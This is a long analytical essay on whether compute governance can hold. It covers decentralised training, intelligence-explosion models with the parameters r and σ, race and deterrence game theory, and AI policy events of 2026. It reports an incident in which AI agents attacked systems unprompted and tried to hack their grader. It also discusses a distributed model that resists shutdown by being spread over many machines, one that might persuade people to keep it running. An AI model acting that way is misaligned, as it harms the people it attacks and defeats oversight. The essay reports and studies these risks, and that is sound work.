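A more recent project avoids synchronisation entirely. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I* describes a competition from June to August 2026 in which each participant tried to improve the current best version of a 10-billion-parameter model. A challenger replaced the champion only if it was reliably better at predicting text, which happened 203 times in 2,163 contests. The losers' computing was mostly wasted, so this is probably an inefficient way to train a model.

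Even the largest of these runs is small by ordinary data-centre standards. In ninety days, about 150 H100s could do as many operations as it took to train Covenant-72B. Open Athena, a non-profit with ten employees on its model-building team, started a run in August 2026 that should take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times as many as Covenant-72B. Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the run was going "almost boringly well".

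### How far pooling over the internet can grow

According to Epoch AI, the largest decentralised runs grew about 600,000-fold between 2020 and the end of 2025, or roughly twentyfold a year. The largest runs overall have grown only about fivefold a year, so the gap has been shrinking fourfold each year. At that rate, a thousandfold gap would close in about five years.

Epoch AI doubts that this will happen, though not for technical reasons. The analysts think that better compression and scheduling could support much larger runs, but that decentralised projects will struggle to attract enough hardware. They consider two precedents:

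- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak in 2020. In 100 days that would come to 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about as many as GPT-4 took. This assumes that the machines work at full speed. At the 40% typical of large training runs, the total would be about 8 × 10²⁴.
- Bitcoin's network has about $30 billion worth of equipment. The same money could pay for an AI data centre of about a gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations, six times Grok 4's.

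Epoch AI estimates from these precedents that the largest decentralised networks could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold. The top of that range depends on paying participants, as Bitcoin does. But owners of good AI chips can already rent them to companies that are short of computing. A decentralised network would have to match what those companies pay while using the chips less efficiently, and earn the money back from a model that competes with better ones.

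If decentralised runs keep growing twentyfold a year from Covenant-72B, a run of about 10²⁵ operations should finish by early 2027. But two newer models, from Pluralis and Dendrite Holdings, were much smaller than Covenant-72B.

Decentralised developers could exceed a treaty's fixed ceiling without catching up with the leading companies. Covenant-72B took about half of the 10²⁴ operations that the draft treaty would allow, so one more year of growth at the old rate would take such runs far above the limit. However, a typical Covenant participant had eight B200s, which count as about 18 H100-equivalents, and that is more hardware than the treaty would let anyone keep outside a monitored site. Projects like these also have to advertise for participants, and an inspector could join as easily as anyone else.

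### Switching off a model that nobody holds

A company can stop a model by cutting the power to its servers. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, warns that nobody could do this alone if thousands of people each held a part of the model. It would keep running as long as enough machines stayed connected to cover all the parts. To stop it, participants would have to disconnect at about the same time, without anyone replacing them. If the model earned them money, they would have a reason to stay, and the more capable it was, the more they would lose by leaving. Long adds that a model able to influence people might persuade them to contribute more hardware.

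Long suggests that in an emergency outsiders could join a training run and ruin it with bad updates. This would work only if the network checked contributions poorly, and any network that pays strangers needs to check them well. If the checks were nearly perfect, governments might have to physically disrupt the network's communications. Bad updates also wouldn't help against a model that had finished training.

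No training network is fully decentralised yet. Kryś and colleagues found none in 2025, and the newer runs still relied on a few organisations. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through storage from one company, Cloudflare, and a validator chose which updates to use. Pluralis ran the services that admitted machines to its run and saved copies of the model. Governments could probably have stopped either run with a few court orders.

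Governments can't recall an open-weight model, but they can still limit how many people use it at once by controlling data centres. Kryś and colleagues warn that a network that distributed inference as well as training could remove this means of control. However, a model whose layers were divided among participants' machines would be easier to eliminate than an open-weight one. Long wants to prevent participants from ever extracting the complete model, because anyone who had it could run it more cheaply elsewhere and the contributors would earn nothing. If every machine holding a particular group of layers then went offline, and nobody had a backup, the model would be lost.

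Long nevertheless believes that decentralisation would reduce the overall danger, because the training data and methods would be public, no single company would control the model, and nobody could remove its safeguards by retraining a private copy. Companies would also have less reason to race if they could build a better model together. Long works for Pluralis, which has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The argument about racing holds only if pooled networks can build better models than any company, and until they can, each network adds another competitor.

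### Do rules on computing still work?

Clark thinks decentralised training could change who can build powerful AI. In *Import AI 409* (April 2025), he observed that much AI policy assumes only a very small number of organisations can gather enough computing. If pooled training produced models that made money, he wrote, "loose federations of organizations" might join that group. He predicted a decentralised training run of 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025, and Covenant-72B was under way by then.

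Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, was already sceptical of compute thresholds. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, he calls the 2023 executive order's threshold a plausible first draft, good enough for getting the leading companies to tell the government about their plans, but he rejects thresholds as a basis for rules that place real burdens on developers. A reader replied on Hyperdimensional that decentralised training threatens far more than thresholds, because governments would lose their least harmful way to enforce laws if hardware became harder to regulate. The reader would much rather see a government shut off a company's data centre than jail its employees.

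Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz consider these fears overstated. They told Transformer, in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, that only about a dozen companies own enough hardware to train a leading model, even if the hardware is spread over many places. A government could track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips went. Cloud companies could share customer records to detect anyone using several of them for one run. Kryś and colleagues agree that chips remain important, because low-communication methods change where developers can put chips but don't reduce how many they need. Large companies can also adopt any method that improves decentralised training.

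This reply is convincing for pacing, which mainly concerns the largest developers. It is less convincing for a halt with a low ceiling, because many more organisations can afford a run of that size. The 150 H100s that could match Covenant-72B in ninety days would have cost about $5 million at their launch price. In a study for MIRI, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) warns that developers could weaken rules based on cluster size by dispersing their hardware, and recommends countermeasures such as chip tracking and whistleblowing.

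Reinforcement learning makes the forecast more uncertain. Ege Erdil, an Epoch AI researcher, told the publication Transformer that the internet is too slow and unreliable for ordinary computers to pretrain a leading model together. But a developer that uses most of its computing to generate attempts for reinforcement learning needs much less communication between sites, and might not need very large buildings or new cables. Erdil cautioned that researchers understand this kind of training less well than pretraining. If it keeps growing as a share of development, inspectors will learn less by looking for large, tightly connected clusters, and will depend more on knowing who owns the chips.

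## Could better software alone reach superintelligence?

Even if every government agreed to stop making AI chips and inspectors knew where all the existing ones were, the world would still have about 40 million H100-equivalents. Companies could use them to run AI systems that look for better software. Each improvement would let the same chips do more research, which might produce further improvements. If this loop were strong enough, AI could reach superintelligence without new hardware, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. A register of chips wouldn't prevent this, because it could happen on registered chips.

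### A feedback loop on fixed hardware

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out a simple model of the loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI can already do every task in AI research and that the number of chips stays fixed. In their example, the chips start by running one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. What happens next depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find:

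- If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down.
- If each takes one and a half times as many (2, 3, 4.5), the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Progress speeds up, and in the model efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

Physical limits would end the second process before then, but nobody knows how much AI could improve first.

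The model describes the strength of the loop with one number, *r*, the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency (*S*) doubles when the total research effort so far (*R*) doubles once, so *S* grows in proportion to *R*^*r*. To double *S*, researchers must multiply *R* by 2^(1/*r*). Since each doubling of *S* also doubles the AI workforce, the next one takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long as the last. The table applies this formula to a first doubling that takes 30 days.

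| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 135% | 32-fold in the first ten months, then slower |
| 0.9 | 108% | More than 400-fold in the first year, then slower |
| 1 | 100% | More than 4,000-fold every year |
| 1.2 | 89% | Unlimited after about nine months |
| 3 | 63% | Unlimited after less than three months |

Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1, but a value somewhat below 1 would still allow large gains before progress slowed. Eth and Davidson think that if *r* were 0.7, the gains might be roughly comparable to a year of recent progress, including the contribution of new hardware. So if governments froze chip production just as AI became able to do all AI research, AI might still make about a year of progress at roughly the recent pace, even without an explosion.

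### Estimates from human research

Nobody can yet measure *r* for fully automated research, so economists estimate it from human research. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For example, Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of running AI models has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold. Dividing the natural logarithms of these figures gives an *r* of 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or about 1.07.

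Tadepalli compares this result with estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and by Ege Erdil and colleagues:

| Field | Source | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Efficiency of running AI models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
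| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one range excludes values below 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 would imply radical acceleration. They calculate that if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

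The historical figures probably overstate what would happen on fixed hardware. Researchers had more computing power every year while they were improving software, so some of the progress that the studies attribute to additional researchers may have come from additional chips. Eth and Davidson estimate that *r* is roughly 1 to 4, but they lower this to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stays fixed.

The simple model also treats a large number of weak researchers as equal to a few excellent ones. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do. Both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still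 need people limit progress, while gains in capability alone would spread the same chips over more tasks without doing more work in total.

Capability seems to be improving fast enough, with an estimated return of 3.45, though the range is 0.60 to 8.22. It is much less clear whether efficiency is improving fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's 200,000 simulations, but he warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion. The model ignores the computing power that experiments need, which makes an explosion look too likely. It also leaves out the extra effect of AI that chooses research directions better than any person can, which makes an explosion look too unlikely.

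### When research has to wait for experiments

Researchers usually have to test a new training method to learn whether it works. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If the number of chips were frozen, a million additional AI researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments.

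How much this matters depends on how well one input can replace the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Let *K* be the computing power for experiments, *L* the amount of research labour and *F* the effective research input, with all three equal to 1 at the start. If labour and computing have equal weight, then

*F* = (½*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½*L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

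At σ = 0.5, with *K* fixed at 1, this simplifies to *F* = 2*L*/(*L* + 1). *F* stays below 2 however large *L* becomes, so even an unlimited number of researchers could not quite double the effective research input. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*, which grows without limit as *L* increases.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
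| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No ceiling |

How far σ is below 1 matters a great deal, though people often debate only whether it is above or below 1. At 0.9, AI might become superintelligent long before research reached its ceiling, whereas at 0.5 research would come close to its ceiling almost at once.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If computing and researchers are good substitutes, the companies should have responded by using far more computing per researcher. They did, and the estimate of σ was 2.58.

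Whitfill and Wu then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models, rather than any particular amount of computing. Those models grew so quickly that a nearly full-sized experiment became more expensive even as computing got cheaper. With this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

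Neither number is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how much computing went to research, from a press report about OpenAI in 2024, and they applied the same ratio to every company and year. The second version therefore assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, even though it is meant to estimate how much those experiments matter. The value of σ matters because an explosion is possible on fixed hardware if both σ and *r* are above 1. If σ is below 1, sustained explosive growth would require software progress to make further progress so much easier that human researchers alone could start an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

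Eth and Davidson suggest several ways round the bottleneck. Better software reduces the computing each experiment needs. AI researchers could plan experiments more carefully and stop them as soon as the result was clear. They could also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. The first suggestion is weaker if experiments have to keep pace with the leading models. A method that cuts the computing needed for experiments tenfold also lets the company train a better final model on the same chips, and researchers would then want to experiment at that model's level.

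Training takes time as well as chips, and the longest runs last three months or more. The workaround for this delay is more convincing. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could cut each run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain left for improving the model.

The gains from better methods are also limited if those methods only help at large scale, as many past ones did. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the methods and *T* is training compute. If *T* stays at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 increases *C* from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* any further has no effect. But they point out that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. After a freeze, developers would have a strong incentive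 to look for methods that suited the chips they had.

### AI research at the leading laboratories in 2026

AI already does much of this work. Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, report figures from Anthropic. AI wrote a few per cent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. It completed 1% of research and development work with only high-level supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August.

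The work AI can't yet do may be the most important. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, it found that AI mostly helps human researchers and can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. METR nevertheless estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause.

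That result bears on a dispute from April. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but the company calculated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times as much help as it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess that researchers working five times as fast would be enough to double the pace, and suggests that the AI Futures Project's model implies about eight times.

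These guesses roughly correspond to different values of σ. With equal weights, doubling research speed takes 40 times the labour if σ is about 0.5, 8 times if it is about 0.6, and 5 times if it is about 0.74. Even a σ of 0.74 would limit the total speed-up to around sevenfold. The comparison is crude, because one researcher who thinks five times as fast is probably worth more than five researchers. But if METR is right that progress had doubled by October, Anthropic's calculation in April was probably too pessimistic, unless its staff became ten times more productive in six months.

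Faster progress becomes an explosion only if it keeps accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much AI would have to help for that to happen, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They took *r* to be about 1 and estimated that each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability, measured as the exponential of the index, by about 6.5%. With these values, the acceleration sustains itself if one more point on the index raises research productivity by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

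Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than a Claude model from February 2025. If researchers became four times as productive over those 16 points, their productivity rose about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, they would have had to become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But they expect the gain per point to be rising, and an average over 16 points wouldn't show a recent increase.

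None of this evidence comes from a company with a fixed number of chips. Anthropic's training compute kept growing, though no faster than before. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A company that keeps adding chips can run more AI researchers without giving up experiments. After a freeze, running more of them would leave less computing for experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also makes compute a condition, predicting that the trend leads to AI that can develop its own successor if it has "enough compute".

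The acceleration might also be limited to work that computers can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics. Progress in biology or politics depends on evidence from the outside world, which arrives more slowly. An AI could then become extremely good at improving its own test scores but remain worse than people at much else, so it would not be superintelligent. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

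### Thorstad's case against an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues against a strong version of the hypothesis, in which self-improving AI gets better at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He says that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth usually ends. For example, world population grew so quickly in the twentieth century that a model from 1960 projected an infinite population by 2026.

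He also argues that good ideas get harder to find. Chip density doubled every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the amount of research needed to sustain that pace rose eighteenfold. AIs doing research would face the same difficulty, because the problems themselves get harder.

The feedback model is consistent with this point, and Thorstad's example fits an explosion quite well. An eighteenfold increase in research effort is about four doublings, and it yielded about 21 doublings of chip density, so *r* was roughly 5. If better chips could have designed their own successors and built the factories, progress would have accelerated despite the falling productivity. But people had to supply the additional effort, so it didn't. It is uncertain whether AI software gives similar returns, and the estimates near 1 support Thorstad more than his own example does.

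Thorstad's third objection is that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If nine-tenths of the work speeds up without limit and the rest doesn't, the whole process gets only ten times faster. This is the same problem as the shortage of experiments, and nobody has a complete answer to it. But a tenfold speed-up would still matter a great deal for hardware control, because it could compress ten years of software progress into one.

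He adds that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather forecasts and the prediction of protein shapes. But that comparison depends on the scale used to measure ability. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. The relevant measure for the feedback loop is how much useful research an AI does, which a company can also increase by running more copies.

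Thorstad's remaining objection is that hardware faces physical limits from energy, the cost of factories and the size of atoms. A freeze on chips would impose a stricter limit than any of these. Software must have limits too, and he suggests that some algorithms may already be close to the best possible.

Even if Thorstad is right about all this, hardware control could still fail. He argues against the prospect of machines that exceed people by as much as people exceed mice. A superintelligence only has to be substantially better than people at all cognitive tasks, and software progress might reach that level before slowing down.

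### Hardware overhang and the human brain

Berglas worried that the world might already have enough computers for a dangerous AI and lack only the software. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg examined that possibility in a 2010 paper on what they called a software-limited singularity. They argued that slow software progress could make the arrival of advanced AI more sudden, rather than more gradual as many people expected. If hardware keeps improving while programmers search for the missing idea, computing will be cheap and plentiful when they find it. The hardware's owners could immediately run many copies of the AI, or much faster ones, and put them to work on further improvements.

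A freeze on chip production would only stop the overhang from growing, and banning large training runs while factories kept making chips would increase it. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI matched expert researchers and cost about as much to run as current systems, one leading developer's existing computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

The human brain is the best evidence that the overhang could be very large. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, Joseph Carlsmith estimated the brain's computing power. One of his methods starts from its 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each synapse passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, and Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 operations to imitate the effect of each signal. Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations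 a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities with the right software, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ was less than 10%.

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 40 million of them could do as much computing as:

- 4 billion brains, if a brain needs 10¹³ operations a second
- 40 million brains, if it needs 10¹⁵
- 400,000 brains, if it needs 10¹⁷
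- 40 brains, if it needs 10²¹.

The hardware would need enough memory as well as speed. If software had to store one byte for each of a brain's 10¹⁴ synapses, one brain would fill the fast memory of about 1,250 H100s, although many copies of the same mind might be able to share most of that memory.

The brain also seems to learn with little computing. Twenty years are about 6 × 10⁸ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain does about 6 × 10²³ operations by age twenty. That is less than the draft treaty's ceiling for a training run and about 1/800 of the estimate for Grok 4's training run. Eth and Davidson take comparisons like this as a sign that training could become far more efficient, so software is unlikely to be close to its limits.

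But the comparison doesn't show that 6 × 10²³ operations would be enough to train a human-level AI, because it leaves out the evolutionary search that shaped a baby's brain over hundreds of millions of years. The brain's design may be compact, as Berglas argued from the small genetic difference between people and chimpanzees, but a short program can still be extremely hard to find. Engineers might need far more computing to discover a brain-like learning method than to use it. The brain shows that human-level thought is possible with modest computing, but we can't infer from it how soon anyone could build such a system or how many experiments that would take.

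### What this means for controlling hardware

If experiments are a severe bottleneck, hardware control works better than the falling cost of training suggests. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, adding any number of AI researchers while computing stayed fixed could at most double the present research input, and diminishing returns would slow progress further. Governments could slow it even more by reducing the computing available for experiments. A hidden group with a few hundred chips would struggle to discover new methods, however many AI researchers it ran.

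A cap on the size of training runs would slow research much less than a cap on the total number of chips. Under the draft treaty, nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, but the existing data centres would remain. A company with a million H100-equivalents could complete an experiment of that size in about 42 minutes, or more than 12,000 of them in a year.

If the bottleneck is weak and *r* is above 1, freezing the world's supply of chips might delay superintelligence by only months once AI can do all the research. A thousandfold gain in training efficiency would cut a training run like Grok 4's from 5 × 10²⁶ operations to 5 × 10²³. Sixteen H100s could finish that in two and a half years, provided the new methods also work on small clusters. A limit designed for today's software would then fail to cover privately owned machines capable of such a run.

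Governments would still have some control through hardware, because AI systems doing research need chips to run on. An intelligence explosion would probably begin at one of the few companies with enough chips for a large AI workforce. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing ways to pause particular AI research workloads in data centres. Inspectors would have to distinguish chips running AI research from chips serving customers, which they can't yet do reliably. They would also have to act before better software let the research move to places they weren't monitoring.

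Companies could help measure how much computing limits AI research before any intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour, possibly supplied by AI, and of computing for experiments, then comparing their progress. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would advance with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If extra researchers made little difference without more computing, a freeze on chips would be much more effective than if extra researchers alone could double the pace.

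## Would rival governments and companies keep to a limit?

A limit on computing would mostly bind the few governments and companies that own the chips, and any of them could gain a large advantage by breaking it while the others obeyed. Vinge thought this kind of competition would defeat any ban. But breaking a limit could start a race that ends badly for everyone, including the winner. A limit would therefore last longer if the participants feared superintelligence more than a rival's lead, and if they would notice cheating quickly.

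### Two governments and one choice

Suppose two governments can each either obey a limit or race to build a superintelligence. The table gives illustrative scores for one of them, depending on what it fears most. Higher scores are better.

| What happens | Score if it most fears coming second | Score if it most fears superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Both obey | 3 | 4 |
| It races and the other obeys | 4 | 3 |
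| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It obeys and the other races | 1 | 1 |

A government that most fears coming second does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It scores 4 instead of 3 if the rival obeys, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. Two such governments would both race and score 2 each, although each would score 3 if both obeyed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A government that fears superintelligence above all would rather obey the limit if the other government does. If both feel this way, neither has a reason to break the limit unless it expects the other to, so mistrust alone could start a race. Suppose each government values joint restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and obeying alone at 1. If *p* is the chance that the other government obeys, obeying scores 4*p* + (1 − *p*) on average and racing scores 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so obeying is better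 when *p* is above one half. If the government valued joint restraint at 6 instead, obeying would be better when *p* is above one quarter.

Inspections help by raising *p*. They could even restrain governments that most fear coming second. Suppose inspectors have a chance *d* of catching a cheat early enough for the other side to start racing too. Cheating then scores 4(1 − *d*) + 2*d* on average, which is less than the 3 for obeying if *d* is above one half. Catching a cheat that early is hard, though, because some of the proposed checks might expose a forbidden training run only after it had finished.

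According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, many American policymakers say that whichever country builds human-level AI first will win the contest between the US and China outright. That belief gives racing alone its high score. Bauschard (2026) doubts it in *The Race to What?*, because making drones takes minerals, factories, energy and engineers as well as a better model, and a lead in one ability may disappear with the next release. Bauschard adds that if AI did become powerful enough to outweigh all those things, there would be little reason to assume that the winning government could still control it. In either case, winning is worth less than the racers suppose, but this won't affect a government's behaviour unless the government believes it.

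### A race in which safety costs time

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between AI developers in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). It works like this:

1. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety work slows the team down, so its final score in the race is *c* − *s*.
3. The team with the highest score builds the AI. With probability *s* the AI is safe. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.
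4. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as the disaster.

If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, all *n* teams choose the same safety level, *s* = μ/(*ne*), or full safety if that exceeds 1. With μ and the teams' enmity *e* both at 1, two teams choose 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If the two teams disliked each other half as much, both would choose full safety. Controlling hardware could reduce the risk by keeping the number of teams small, since a team without chips can't compete.

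When all competitors can see each other's capabilities, the leader has to consider how the runner-up will respond. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can win by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Its average gain would then also be just under *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, its average gain is (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is enmity. It stays behind as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. At the highest enmity, *e* = 1, so the leader can choose a safety level no higher than Δ without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it.

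With two teams and the same values as before, the average risk is 67% when capabilities are public, compared with 50% when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. This complicates compute governance, because a register of chips would show each government how close its rivals were. The register would support an agreement while it lasted, but if the agreement collapsed, both sides would start racing with unusually good information about each other.

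The model simplifies by assuming one race with one winner, no way to make or enforce a deal, and a fixed trade-off between safety and speed. Amodei disputes the last assumption, arguing that a company known for responsible practices attracts better staff and customers, so rivals copy the practices. His evidence is mostly Anthropic's own recruiting experience. Rivals also seem more likely to copy practices that require little sacrifice than to give up a year of progress.

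### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states might hold each other back without a treaty, an idea they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seemed close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start by spying, then secretly corrupt training runs, then attack data centres or power stations with computer viruses, and use missiles as a last resort. States that expected this wouldn't bother trying to build such an AI. In the table above, a state would no longer get the 4 for racing alone.

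The three authors think this already roughly describes the situation between the great powers. To make it more stable, they want governments to state clearly what would provoke each response, build data centres far from cities, and allow some inspection so that nobody attacks by mistake. Like chip controls, their plan depends on large clusters being easy to find and damage. Sabotage would get harder if dangerous training needed less hardware or could move between many sites.

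Critics object that a saboteur has to know when to act. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everybody can see, but a government sabotaging a rival's AI project would strike first, based on a guess about what an unreleased model can do. Jason Ross Arnold (2025) called this an observability problem. If AI research can accelerate for months inside existing data centres, outsiders might see very little until it was too late. They might also bomb a project that was never dangerous.

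Earlier attacks on nuclear programmes had mixed results. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later found that the attack pushed Iraq into a larger, secret weapons programme. The Stuxnet virus ruined about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and continued. Neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons, but the United States or China could if one of its data centres were attacked.

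The threat of sabotage could also provoke the war it is meant to prevent. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if they thought American companies were close to human-level AI. The best reply to these objections is that sabotage can deter without being certain to succeed. A government may hesitate to spend a hundred billion dollars on a project if it has even a one-in-three chance of losing it. Sabotage is therefore a plausible way to back up a treaty that already defines the forbidden act and provides inspectors, but it is much riskier as a substitute for such a treaty.

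### What companies and the White House did in 2026

The leading companies began to call for restraint after an incident in the summer. Amodei describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that 1,134 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter in July asking the US government to develop the means to control the pace of AI development.

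Amodei published his pacing plan on 11 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day, and so did Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman promised to match the plan's offer of employee-like access for outside evaluators and said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a new law or an exemption from competition law. It doesn't report either man accepting a cap on computing. The endorsements show that Altman and Musk want others to slow down with them, as players in a stag hunt would, but a company hoping to slow its competitors would say the same.

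Some observers suspected that Anthropic had a commercial motive for urging a slowdown. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out in June that the company had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion days before it published a report calling for one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition for money encourages recklessness but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially with the leading company guiding it. That objection is a good argument for letting a government decide, but it doesn't settle whether slowing down is wise.

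David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own. He said the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). But he opposed suspending competition law, because he thought this would let them form a cartel, and any approval process that would replace product liability. He said of the wider alarm, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

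Sacks has a point about cartels, since companies that agree to release fewer products can keep prices high and newcomers out. But competition law is one reason rivals can't simply agree to hold back, and a company that slows down alone loses ground to Google, Meta and the Chinese developers. Liability works when a court can make a company pay for the harm afterwards, but a catastrophe could cost far more than any company owns, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter companies too little.

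Trump told reporters on 13 September that "whoever wins with AI wins", and that guardrails were possible but "negative forces" were raising dangers that wouldn't happen. Two weeks later he nevertheless brought OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to the White House, and they signed a one-page accord that he called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks treated it as the solution. The accord has no penalties and leaves each company to police itself.

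The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had publicly called for AI development to slow down, but their government had declined to organise a slowdown. No limit resulted, even though conditions were much more favourable to one than Vinge's argument would predict.

### How far the United States could slow down alone

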